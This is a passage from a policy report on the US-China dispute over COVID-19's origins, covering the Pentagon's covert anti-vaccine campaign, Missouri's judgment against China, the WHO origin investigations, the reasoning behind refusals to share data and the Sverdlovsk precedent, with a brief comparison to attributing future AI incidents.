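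China can't have objected to every inquiry, because on 19 May it co-sponsored a WHO resolution, backed by more than 130 countries, that called for a search for the virus's animal source. The resolution left the details to WHO and did not single China out. Australia was a close American ally and had already angered Beijing by excluding Huawei from its 5G network when it proposed an inquiry. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, only one of which was the call for an inquiry. Uncertainty about the origin gave Australia a reason to call for one, but China probably punished it so severely in large part because of the older disputes.

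### The Pentagon's covert campaign

While the two governments argued in public, the US military ran a secret campaign against Chinese vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021, several months into Biden's presidency. Reuters exposed it in June 2024 after interviewing more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers. TimesLIVE's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) contains the full investigation.

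Soldiers and contractors at an air base in Tampa, Florida, ran fake social media accounts. Reuters found at least 300 on X, then called Twitter, that posed as Filipinos. Nearly all dated from summer 2020 and spread a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The posts disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. Another part of the campaign told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. X traced more than 150 accounts to that part. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them.

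Officers said they wanted to answer China's false claims about the origin and counter the influence it was gaining by supplying masks and vaccines. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one of them told Reuters. At least six senior State Department officials objected, and Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that Facebook's staff had easily spotted the accounts. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about COVID-19 continued into the summer.

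When Reuters published its findings, a senior defence official acknowledged the propaganda but gave no details, and a Pentagon spokesperson pointed to China's own disinformation. (The US Justice Department has accused Chinese intelligence officers of using fake accounts to promote the Fort Detrick story.) The Pentagon was more open with the Philippine government. In a document dated 25 June 2024, it admitted spreading propaganda against Sinovac, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). It described the campaign in the document as "misaligned with our priorities", The Express Tribune reports. It also said that the messages about vaccines and the virus's origins had stopped in August 2021, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US military admits 'missteps' for anti-vax propaganda*.

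Zhao's claim about the army helped to provoke the campaign, but the Pentagon had obtained the authority to run it before the pandemic. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in such operations against China and Russia. Trump also authorised the CIA that year to use social media to turn Chinese opinion against Beijing. A former Pentagon leader told Reuters that the pandemic was a "bolt of energy" for a counteroffensive that others had wanted for years. Doubts about a vaccine's safety also have nothing to do with where the virus began. The campaign is therefore better evidence of the effects of rivalry than of uncertainty about the origin.

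### Missouri's judgment and the Chinese countersuit

Missouri sued China on 21 April 2020, as accusations that the virus came from a laboratory were increasing. It named nine defendants, including the Chinese state, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It alleged that negligence at the institute had let the virus escape, that the government had hidden the danger, and that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment while the rest of the world was unaware.

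American law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, and in January 2024 a federal appeals court held that this immunity barred all of Missouri's claims against China except the one about hoarding. Writing for the majority in *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China*, Stras (2024) reasoned that decisions such as punishing doctors or allowing large gatherings were matters of policy, however unwise. The court also found the link between research in Wuhan and closed schools in Missouri too indirect, because it depended on the actions of too many other people, including infected travellers and the American officials who ordered the closures. It allowed the hoarding claim because buying up masks was a commercial act that could directly cause a shortage in Missouri.

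None of the Chinese defendants appeared in court, and *Missouri v PRC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025) treated Missouri's evidence as uncontested. On 7 March 2025 the judge ordered the defendants to pay $24,488,825,457. The sum is the $8.04 billion in tax revenue that Missouri had lost or would lose by 2051, plus about $123 million in extra spending on protective equipment, tripled under antitrust law. *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* (Dodge, 2025) objects that the court never discussed how much of the loss the hoarding had caused. Missouri was among the last states to issue a stay-at-home order, for instance. Dodge also points out that the court treated the nine defendants as one, although local officials may have known things that Beijing did not.

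The judge did not need to decide where the virus had come from. The court noted that American agencies disagree about the origin and said that "either theory" shows China knew of the virus long before everyone else. This doesn't follow, since an infected animal could start an outbreak weeks before any official noticed. The court also thought China had probably known of the virus as early as September 2019, before the period when Pekar and colleagues place the first human infection with lineage B. Still, the judgment shows that China's critics could base a very large claim on late warning and hoarded masks alone. Mississippi won a similar judgment for $25 billion in November 2025.

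Three of the defendants, the Wuhan city government, the WIV and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have sued back in Wuhan with a complaint dated 30 April 2025. It accuses Missouri and two former attorneys general of defaming them with false claims of a cover-up and hoarding, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. Missouri disclosed the suit in December 2025, after it had asked federal officials to help it collect its own award (Hollingsworth, 2025). The plaintiffs want public apologies in outlets including the New York Times, CNN and the People's Daily, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. On 3 November 2026 the Wuhan court announced that it had formally accepted the case. The plaintiffs are seeking 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri*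 (2026).

Hubei province, another of the nine defendants, has hired a large American law firm to fight the ruling in the United States, Wong (2026) reports in *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling*. Missouri says the challenge comes too late, according to The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, in *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026).

Neither side is likely to collect much. Missouri has begun serving its judgment on six of the nine defendants, which it must do before seizing their property, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China*. But it can seize a foreign government's property only if that property was used for the hoarding, and Dodge finds it hard to imagine such a case. If an American court allowed a wider seizure, China could retaliate against American property in China.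 The suits are probably more useful to the plaintiffs as a way to tell their side of the story unopposed in court.

### Testing the two explanations

The unclear origin may have driven the accusations, because neither government could quickly prove the other wrong. But rivalry and failures at home might have led to the accusations whatever the virus's source.

The exchange in March 2020 suggests that uncertainty played some part. Trump said he had adopted the new name for the virus because China was falsely blaming American soldiers. TimesLIVE quotes him as saying, "I have to call it where it came from." Zhao said he was responding to American politicians. Both men were arguing about the virus's origin. If scientists had found an infected animal in the market's supply chain by early March, it would have been much harder to convince people of Zhao's theory.

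But in March hardly any scientists outside China doubted that the virus had first infected people in or near Wuhan, though they disagreed about how. Zhong and Zhao had no evidence for their suggestions. Chinese officials were partly creating the uncertainty they relied on, and the government's restrictions on research into the origin then helped to keep the question open. The quarrel therefore caused some of the uncertainty.

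The timing of the accusations fits domestic politics better than it fits uncertainty about the origin. The origin was at least as unclear in January as in April, but China began making its claims only when it had a success to protect, and the main American accusations came as the death toll rose. The United States had recorded over 1,000 deaths when the presidents spoke in late March and more than 60,000 by the end of April, with an election six months away. In April, the news site Politico published a 57-page memo in which Republican strategists advised Senate candidates to attack China and not to defend Trump's record. The first of its main lines of attack was that China had covered up the virus. Candidates could have made that accusation just as well if everyone had known where the virus came from.

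A comparison with SARS also counts against uncertainty as the main cause.

| Episode | Was the origin clear at the time? | Was China's warning late? | Were the governments already rivals? | Were there many American deaths? | Did the governments trade accusations about the origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Only partly | Yes, by months | Much less so | No | No |
| COVID-19, January–February 2020 | No | Yes, by weeks | Yes | No | No |
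| COVID-19, March–May 2020 | No | Yes, by weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The origin was unclear and the warning came late in all three episodes, so together they were not enough to set off official accusations. Rivalry was not enough either, because the two governments were already rivals in January 2020. The deaths seem to have made the difference, though three episodes can't rule out other causes. They also can't show what would have happened if everyone had known the source, because nobody knew it from the start in any of them.

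A later dispute between the same governments suggests that a known origin does not always prevent accusations. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China acknowledged owning the balloon but said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while the United States said it was a spy balloon. The American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing over the dispute.

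Opinion polls suggest that many Americans blamed China without believing in a lab leak. In a Pew Research Center survey in summer 2020, 78% put a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the virus's global spread on the Chinese government's initial handling of the outbreak. In a YouGov poll that May, 54% thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory. If both figures are right, at least 24% of Americans blamed China's handling without holding the laboratory view, though the polls had different samples and were about two months apart. Pew also found that unfavourable views of China rose 13 points between 2018 and 2019, from 47% to 60%, before the outbreak was known. They rose by the same amount, to 73%, between 2019 and summer 2020.

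A known origin could also have made the dispute worse. In June 2021, 83% of American voters told the pollster HarrisX that they would support action against China if evidence showed that the virus had come from a Wuhan laboratory. The question was hypothetical, and without the same question about an animal origin, we can't tell how much the source matters to voters. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen groups different accounts of the origin, then asked each group about cooperating with China. Still, proof of a laboratory accident would plausibly have hardened American demands and given Beijing more to deny. Proof of an infected market animal would have weakened the claims about Fort Detrick and the WIV. But the complaints about the late warning and the hoarding would have remained, and China would also have faced the complaint that it had let traders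 go on selling live wild animals after SARS.

The unclear origin does more to explain why the dispute has lasted than why it began. By March 2023, with a different president in office and the emergency nearly over, the share of Americans who believed the virus came from a laboratory had risen to 66% (53% among Democrats). Anger over a late warning tends to fade, but a new intelligence judgment or leaked document can reopen the question of origin at any time. The White House page and the Chinese white paper both appeared in April 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

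So the unclear origin probably did more to shape and prolong the accusations than to start them. This makes it worth preparing to attribute AI incidents, but it also limits what attribution can achieve. Suppose an AI system escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese hospitals, and Washington told Beijing a week late. Proof that the escape was an accident would rebut the charge that it was an attack, but Beijing could still complain about the delay. If Chinese leaders were facing public anger over the damage, they would also have a reason to dispute the proof.

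## Why no investigation satisfied both governments

A finding that both governments accepted could have ended much of the dispute, because doubt about the origin has kept it going. WHO tried twice to produce one. It published a joint study with China in March 2021, then set up a permanent panel of experts, which issued reports in 2022 and 2025. The United States and its allies thought the joint study depended too heavily on the Chinese government, while China thought the follow-up was an attempt to blame it. WHO could not compel either side to hand over anything.

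### The terms of the joint study

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked the organisation to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus and its route into people. China co-sponsored the resolution, whose wording assumed an animal origin. By 31 July WHO and China had agreed on terms of reference, which are available in a draft marked as final (WHO, 2020). The terms divided the work into two phases. The first consisted of short studies in Wuhan to search hospital records, death registers and stored blood for earlier cases, interview the first known patients, and trace the animals and goods sold at the Huanan market. The second would follow leads from the first, in China or abroad.

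The terms included a promise not to exclude any hypothesis, but none of the listed studies examined a laboratory. The closest was a suggestion that tests of stored blood might include laboratory workers. The terms also let Chinese scientists start before the foreign scientists arrived, and the international team was to build on existing work rather than repeat it. This made some sense in the summer of 2020, when travel was difficult and evidence was disappearing. It also meant that Chinese institutions would collect the data and the foreign scientists would review them.

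The terms required China to agree to the final team of visiting experts. According to the joint report, published by WHO (2021), the organisation advertised for experts in August 2020, chose ten from the applicants and government nominees, and sent China the list on 30 September. China replied on 15 October that it had no objection. Seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten, to match the 17 Chinese members. Peter Ben Embarek, a food-safety specialist at WHO, and Liang Wannian, a senior Chinese health official, led the joint team.

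The expert from the United States was Peter Daszak, the president of the EcoHealth Alliance, which had worked with the WIV for years and had submitted the DEFUSE proposal. WHO reviewed the members' declarations of interest and decided that none would interfere with the work. That is hard to accept for Daszak, since a leak from the WIV would have been a disaster for the EcoHealth Alliance too. He knew the institute's research better than most outsiders, but the team could have interviewed him about it without making him a member.

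### Four weeks in Wuhan

The study in Wuhan ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, more than a year after the outbreak. The foreign members spent the first two weeks in hotel quarantine, talking to their Chinese colleagues by video. Health rules kept them under monitoring for the next two weeks, so they had to agree every visit and interview in advance. They went to hospitals, disease-control offices, a community centre, an exhibition about the city's fight against COVID-19 and two markets, including the Huanan market, which had stood empty for a year. They visited the WIV on 3 February.

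Staff at 233 Chinese health institutions had gone through 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and found 92 patients who might have had COVID-19. Later tests and a second review ruled out all 92. The two sides still agreed to repeat the search, because the first had used an early definition of the disease that missed many cases. The team also traced the suppliers of the market's wildlife traders back to farms, some of them in provinces where bats carry related viruses. This was probably the study's best lead on an animal source, and in 2025 WHO's experts were still asking for a full investigation of those farms and traders.

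The WHO team did not get the raw records of the 174 patients known to have fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said it had asked for "line listings", which record the questions put to each patient, the answers and how investigators analysed them. China gave it only a summary, according to Business Recorder's *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data*. Without the listings, the team's foreign members could not check whether interviewers had asked every patient the same questions about the market, or how hard anyone had looked for patients elsewhere. Much of the later argument over the market cases is about these two points.

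In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), Ben Embarek said that Chinese privacy law, like that of many countries, restricts sending personal details abroad. He added that the records were hard to put into a usable form because they came from hundreds of health centres. The second reason is fair for 76,000 files but much weaker for 174. The privacy argument isn't strong either because, according to Dwyer, investigators normally remove names from line listings. Dwyer would not guess at China's motive, and said WHO staff felt they had received far more data on this trip than in the whole previous year.

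### The ranking of four pathways

At the end of the visit the team rated four ways in which the virus could have reached people.

| Pathway | Rating | Did the team propose further studies of it? |
|---|---|---|
| From a bat or similar host through another animal | Likely to very likely | Yes |
| Directly from a bat or similar host | Possible to likely | Yes |
| On frozen food or its packaging | Possible | Yes |
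| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | No |

The ratings are opinions expressed in words, on a scale that WHO calls arbitrary. The team's Chinese and foreign members set the ratings by consensus, so either half could block a rating it disliked.

The team's decision to rank frozen food above a laboratory incident is difficult to defend. The team accepted that it would have been "extraordinary" for frozen food to bring the virus to Wuhan in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely anywhere. It also accepted that laboratory accidents happen and that the WIV had sequenced the closest known relative of the virus. Its case against a laboratory incident was that no laboratory had a record of a closer relative, that blood tests of the staff had found no infections and that the laboratories were well managed. These assurances all came from the laboratories or from Chinese officials.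 Ben Embarek said that the team had not audited the laboratories and had relied on hours of discussion with their staff and managers. Such discussions can do little to rule out an accident that somebody is hiding, so "extremely unlikely" was far too strong.

The members have described the ranking differently. Dwyer said in February 2021 that the members' view of the laboratory hypothesis was unanimous and not a political concession. That August, Ben Embarek told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that the Chinese side had at first not wanted the report to mention a laboratory, and had agreed only on condition that it not recommend specific studies of the idea. Both accounts could be true, because the foreign scientists may have thought a leak improbable and still have bargained over the wording.

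### Objections from both sides

The joint report came out on 30 March 2021, and WHO's own director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, criticised it the same day. He told member states that the team had struggled to get raw data, that China needed to provide data and biological samples from at least September 2019, and that the assessment of a laboratory incident had not been extensive enough. He offered to send specialists to investigate that possibility (UN News, 2021). Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, complained that the study had started late and "lacked access to complete, original data and samples". Their statement, published by the UK government as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*, is milder than the American accusations of 2020. In it, the governments support more research on animals and do not mention laboratories.

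In mid-July Tedros presented a plan for the second phase. Four of its five parts continued existing work on early cases, animals, markets and the wildlife trade. The fifth was an audit of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first cases. Tedros also said there had been "a premature push" to play down the laboratory theory (Fletcher and Hoecklin, 2021, *China Rejects WHO Plan for Next Phase of COVID Origins Investigation*).

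China rejected the plan on 22 July. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of the National Health Commission, called it impossible to accept and contrary to common sense. He argued that WHO's experts had already visited the laboratory and found a leak extremely unlikely, and said, "We ought to respect their conclusions" (Wang and Zhang, 2021, *Chinese officials say WHO's tracing proposal 'unacceptable'*). China wanted the second phase to focus on animals and on early cases in other countries. Liang cited reported traces of the virus in a skin sample from Italy and in sewage from Brazil, both from November 2019. The foreign ministry again asked what was hidden at Fort Detrick. The White House called China's position irresponsible and dangerous.

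The wording that let the two halves of the team agree in February gave China its grounds for refusing in July. If Ben Embarek's account of the bargaining is right, the foreign members gave up a lot to get a joint text. China had a reasonable complaint, since the terms it accepted in 2020 did not list laboratory audits. But those terms also did not rule out any hypothesis, and they left the second phase open so that it could respond to what the first had found or failed to find.

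WHO could have dropped the laboratory audits and kept the other four parts of its plan. That might have produced useful findings about the wildlife farms. But the problem of the patient records would have remained, because WHO was requesting them under parts of the plan unrelated to laboratories. The United States would also have been very unlikely to accept a second study that left out a laboratory origin, which its president had just told the intelligence agencies to examine.

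### A panel without powers

WHO responded by creating the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a permanent panel of 27 experts. In the terms of reference, WHO (2021) asked the panel to independently evaluate the available findings on the virus's origin and advise on what to study next. Its members can read papers, question scientists and ask governments for documents, but they have no more power to enter a laboratory than the rest of WHO.

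SAGO's first report, in June 2022, recommended further study of every serious possibility, including a laboratory accident. In a footnote, three members, from China, Russia and Brazil, objected to more work on the laboratory theory, saying that no new evidence called the joint study's conclusion into question. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the theory a lie made up by anti-China forces.

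The second report is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). After 52 meetings, the panel judged that the published evidence best supports spillover from animals, though not conclusively. It found nothing to support the frozen-food theory and no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. It could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to assess one. Four of the ten outside experts from the joint study, Thea Fischer, John Watson, Hung Nguyen-Viet and Elmoubasher Farag, co-wrote the new report. In 2021 they had joined a consensus that such an accident was extremely unlikely. No direct evidence of an accident had appeared since then, but the new report treats the missing laboratory records as a gap in the evidence, whereas the old one had accepted the laboratories' assurances.

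WHO had asked China several times for early genetic sequences, details of market animals, information about laboratory work, and the health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan. The health records would help test American reports that some WIV researchers fell ill in autumn 2019. The panel had no raw data from any source. WHO had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the origin, and had not received everything it needed from them either. Germany's foreign intelligence service favours a laboratory origin, while the American agencies are divided. Both governments have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since releasing intelligence can expose the people or methods that obtained it. President Trump had also ordered the United States to leave WHO five months earlier, and the White House had already announced its own conclusion about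 the origin.

Four members of the panel also asked WHO not to list them as authors: Yungui Yang of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia's Pasteur Institute, Sowath Ly of the Pasteur Institute in Cambodia and Carlos Morel of Brazil. Morel also resigned on 13 June 2025, two weeks before publication. Yang, Dedkov and Morel were the three who had objected in 2022. The report came out without the name of Yang, the panel's Chinese member. WHO gives no reasons for the withdrawals, and it would be unfair to assume that governments ordered them. Morel's in particular is hard to explain that way.

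The Chinese government held that it had already done its share. The National Health Commission had described the first phase in 2021 as an outstanding example of international cooperation. The official chronicle in China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) calls China's part in it open and transparent. In its April 2025 white paper, the government argued that the next stage of the search should take place in the United States.

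### Data that appeared and then vanished

Two other episodes convinced many people that China was hiding evidence. In June 2021 Jesse Bloom, the American virologist who later analysed the market swabs, reported that genetic data from early patients in Wuhan had disappeared from a database run by the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers at Wuhan University had submitted the data in March 2020 and asked for their removal three months later. The agency complied, as it normally does when the owners of data ask. Bloom found copies of the files in cloud storage and reconstructed 13 partial genomes from them.

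The researchers had told the agency that they were updating the data and sending them to another database, but Bloom couldn't find them in any other database. At the press conference of 22 July 2021, Zeng said that a journal had accidentally cut the passage in the researchers' paper saying where to find the data, and that the researchers had then concluded they no longer needed to keep the data in the agency's database. They put the files in a Chinese database that month. The two explanations don't fit together very well, but the researchers had published the main mutations in the paper itself, which suggests they weren't trying to keep them secret. Bloom thought the sequences showed that the viruses from the market did not represent all those circulating early in Wuhan, but the sequences don't favour a laboratory origin over an animal one.

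The second episode involved GISAID, an international database where scientists share viral genomes. Early in 2023, scientists at the Chinese CDC uploaded genetic data from their swabs of the Huanan market. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the files on 4 March, and an international group of scientists downloaded them and contacted the Chinese team. GISAID soon removed the files from public view at the Chinese team's request, but the international group kept its copies and presented its analysis to SAGO. On 17 March, Tedros said that China could and should have shared the data three years earlier. The Chinese team released the data with a paper in April.

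These data placed the virus and raccoon dog DNA in the same swabs, which gave some support to spillover, the account that would clear the WIV. A government that was only trying to hide a laboratory accident should have wanted to publish them in 2020. The Chinese scientists may just have wanted to finish their own paper first. Officials may also have found the evidence embarrassing because it drew attention to a live-animal trade that the authorities had failed to control after SARS. Whatever the reason, Chinese institutions held back evidence that would have helped China against the most serious charge.

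### What a refusal to share proves

China's refusals, which people often treat as a sign of guilt, are weaker evidence of guilt if innocent governments would often refuse too.

Suppose that an outside observer thinks it equally likely that a laboratory in the accused state caused an outbreak (call that state "guilty") or that it did not. The observer believes that a guilty state would hide its data 80% of the time and an innocent one 70% of the time. The state then refuses to share. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is guilty is

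(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

The refusal raises the observer's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 53%. If innocent states hid their data only 20% of the time, rather than 70%, the estimate would rise to 80%. Observers who began with different suspicions would reach different estimates.

| Probability of guilt before the refusal | After it, if 70% of innocent states refuse | After it, if 20% of innocent states refuse |
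|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 94% |

Much of the disagreement between Washington and Beijing is about how an innocent government would behave. American officials tend to reason that it would open its records to clear its name. Chinese officials describe a laboratory audit as an insult that presumes guilt, so in their view an innocent government would naturally refuse. Two people could therefore agree on what China withheld and still disagree about whether withholding it suggests guilt.

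For China, the higher figure seems closer to the truth. Its government hid the SARS outbreak, which nobody attributes to a laboratory accident, and withheld market data that would have helped its case. Other governments guard such records too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, partly because inspectors might learn secrets from its defence programmes and companies. It also has not invited WHO into Fort Detrick, in Maryland, but few people outside China take that as evidence that the virus came from there.

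Americans recently had the same argument about a former US official. On 29 July 2026 Anthony Fauci, the former infectious-disease chief whom the White House blames for promoting the natural-origin account, declined more than 100 times to answer a Senate committee's questions. Anderson (2026) reports in *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* that Fauci had never declined to answer in over 250 earlier appearances before Congress. In *Open the Files*, Harrison and Sachs (2026) call for an independent inquiry with the power to compel evidence, but they accept that silence is a constitutional right and not proof of guilt. A careful lawyer might advise an innocent client to stay silent before a hostile committee, so innocent people often refuse to answer there as well.

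If ten refusals all follow from one decision to share nothing, they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Counting them separately would raise the estimate from 50% to 79%, even assuming that 70% of innocent states refuse. How suspicious a refusal is also depends on what the government withholds. An innocent state has good reason to hesitate before opening a laboratory's entire records, because they could expose unrelated secrets. Releasing an anonymous list of 174 patients would do it much less harm, so refusing that is a little more suspicious. But the list could embarrass officials over a late warning or a badly run market, so refusing to release it is still not specific evidence of a laboratory origin.

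In theory, a state could gain a lot by being open. For example, an observer might start with a 50% probability that a state is guilty, and expect 80% of innocent states but only 20% of guilty ones to share their data. If the state then shared data the observer believed, that probability would fall to 20%. Beijing had little reason to expect this benefit, because when it let the joint team in on its own terms, its critics dismissed the result and asked for more.

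One remedy is for the two governments to agree in advance exactly which records each would hand over after an accident. An innocent government would then have less excuse to refuse, and the other side could infer more from a refusal. The general duty to share information under the International Health Regulations was too vague to have this effect for line listings or freezer inventories. An agreement on AI incidents would have to name the records, and probably the people allowed to see them.

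### How the Sverdlovsk case opened

An earlier dispute of this kind was eventually resolved. In April 1979, an outbreak of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock, began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). It killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, which would have pointed to a breach of the treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. It maintained this for more than a decade, and in 1988 it sent doctors to Washington to present the evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading American expert on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible at the time.

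The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in May 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Meselson and colleagues, including Russian scientists, visited the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked from an official list of the dead, asked relatives and survivors where each victim had been, and compared the locations with old weather records. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on a single day shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The team published its findings in 1994.

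Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, were also important to the investigation. They had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes, although the KGB had confiscated the hospitals' records. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The case opened because the government changed, people inside the country had saved evidence, and outsiders could finally talk to the families. The outsiders never inspected the laboratory, but the other evidence was enough without it.

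More evidence about COVID-19's origins could still emerge. Doctors in Wuhan may have copies of patient files, or scientists may have freezer lists, and a later Chinese government might feel less need to protect the present one. Some of the evidence is also outside China. The biologist Richard Ebright told Fletcher and Hoecklin that the EcoHealth Alliance, its American funders and the journals that handled the WIV's papers might all hold relevant records. IANS's *Covid victims deserve truth and US can compel China* (2026) summarises a commentary which argues that Washington can largely establish for itself what research its own agencies paid for. These records would not replace those in Wuhan, but an American release might be a useful test of whether Washington wants the evidence or only wants to accuse China.

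COVID-19's origin would be harder to trace than that of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so each victim in Sverdlovsk had been somewhere the bacteria were in the air. People with COVID-19 infect each other, often without feeling ill, so a map of the known patients shows where the virus was spreading by December 2019, which may not be where it began. Investigators would also need to check any confession, since a new government might have reasons to blame the old one. A stored sample or a dated laboratory record would be far more convincing than another map.

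The best chance of an inquiry acceptable to both governments was probably in February 2020, before either had officially accused the other. An international team that included Americans was in China that month, and some of its members went to Wuhan, but the team's job was to study the response to the epidemic. It noted that nobody knew how the first patients had caught the virus. The team could have proposed that China seal duplicate samples and patient records and leave them with a neutral party, deciding later who could examine them. China might well have refused, since it had placed the samples under central control on 3 January. But this would have been a smaller request than an audit of the WIV, and neither government would have had to concede anything about the cause.

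## What the dispute did to the fight against the virus

Doctors could treat COVID-19 without knowing where the virus came from, so a bitter quarrel over its origin need not have caused many deaths. The harm done by the quarrel itself is the difference between 2020 and an imagined year in which China was just as slow to share data and the United States made the same decisions at home, but the two governments did not quarrel. By that measure, the quarrel clearly damaged diplomacy and preparations for the next pandemic, but its effect on deaths in 2020 is much harder to find.

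### A missing statement and a late resolution

On 25 March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that doesn't include China, met by video. The United States, as host, had circulated a draft statement that used the name "Wuhan virus" throughout. The draft accused China of suppressing data that could have halted the virus and condemned false stories that blamed the United States for creating it, according to BuzzFeed News, which saw the draft. European governments would not accept the name, and the ministers issued no joint statement.

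The practical loss from the failed G7 statement was probably small. Each country published its own account instead. The British one listed funding for WHO among the priorities, and Global Affairs Canada's *Readout* (2020) also records support for WHO's response. One European diplomat told BuzzFeed News that the name was a detail and that the seven countries agreed on substance, while another worried that each country would now interpret the agreement differently. The Associated Press' *G-7 foreign ministers spar over coronavirus amid pandemic* (2020) reports that American officials said the ministers had never planned a joint statement and pointed out that the G7's finance ministers had issued one a day earlier, using the name COVID-19. On 26 March the leaders of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, jointly declared their full support for WHO.

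The UN Security Council's delay was longer, at 100 days. On 23 March the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight the virus, and the Council did not back him until 1 July. WHO had counted about 15,000 deaths from the virus at the time of his appeal and 503,862 by the eve of the vote, according to UN News (2020). A faster vote would have prevented very few of those deaths, since most of them occurred in countries at peace.

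The Americans at first wanted the Security Council's resolution on the coronavirus to say "Wuhan virus". After President Trump suspended funding to WHO in April, they also refused to let it mention WHO. According to International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), China wanted to block any criticism of its own record and saw a chance to embarrass Washington for abandoning WHO. In May diplomats from both countries were ready to accept an indirect reference to WHO, but Washington overruled its negotiators. According to Global News' *UN demands stop to key worldwide conflicts in resolution to tackle coronavirus*, the final text mentions neither WHO nor "transparency", a word the Americans had insisted on. It only takes note of a General Assembly resolution that refers to WHO.

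Armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively to Guterres by early April, but many were fighting again by July. A month after the vote, International Crisis Group judged that the resolution's practical effects were "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it in offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. A resolution in April might have preserved a few truces, although International Crisis Group doubts this.

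The other members of the Council bear some responsibility. A few of them wanted to force a vote in early May to see whether either power would use its veto, but France and Tunisia, which were leading the talks, held back. Permanent members have vetoed recommendations many times, for instance on admitting new states to the UN, so Pavone seems wrong to argue, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, that the United States could not have vetoed the text because it was only a recommendation. Pavone is more persuasive in comparing the delay with the Council's response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, when Washington worked with Beijing to promote a much stronger resolution. The Council also had an easier job that year, because the UN already had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help.

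### The American withdrawal from WHO

In May 2020 Trump said the United States would leave WHO, which he called "China-centric" and accused of promoting Chinese disinformation. SABC News reports that WHO denies this. The Trump administration gave formal notice on 6 July, to take effect a year later, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. The United States therefore remained a member throughout the emergency, though it held back money in the first year.

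Trump ordered a second withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), from the US health department (HHS), gives three reasons: WHO's mishandling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. In a joint statement that HHS published the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. went further and accused WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives. The leaked recordings from January 2020, in which WHO staff complained about the lack of data from China, suggest otherwise.

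Washington also objected to the cost. The United States had recently been paying about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions a year, according to an HHS fact sheet. More than four-fifths of that was voluntary, so the government could have cut most of its spending and remained a member.

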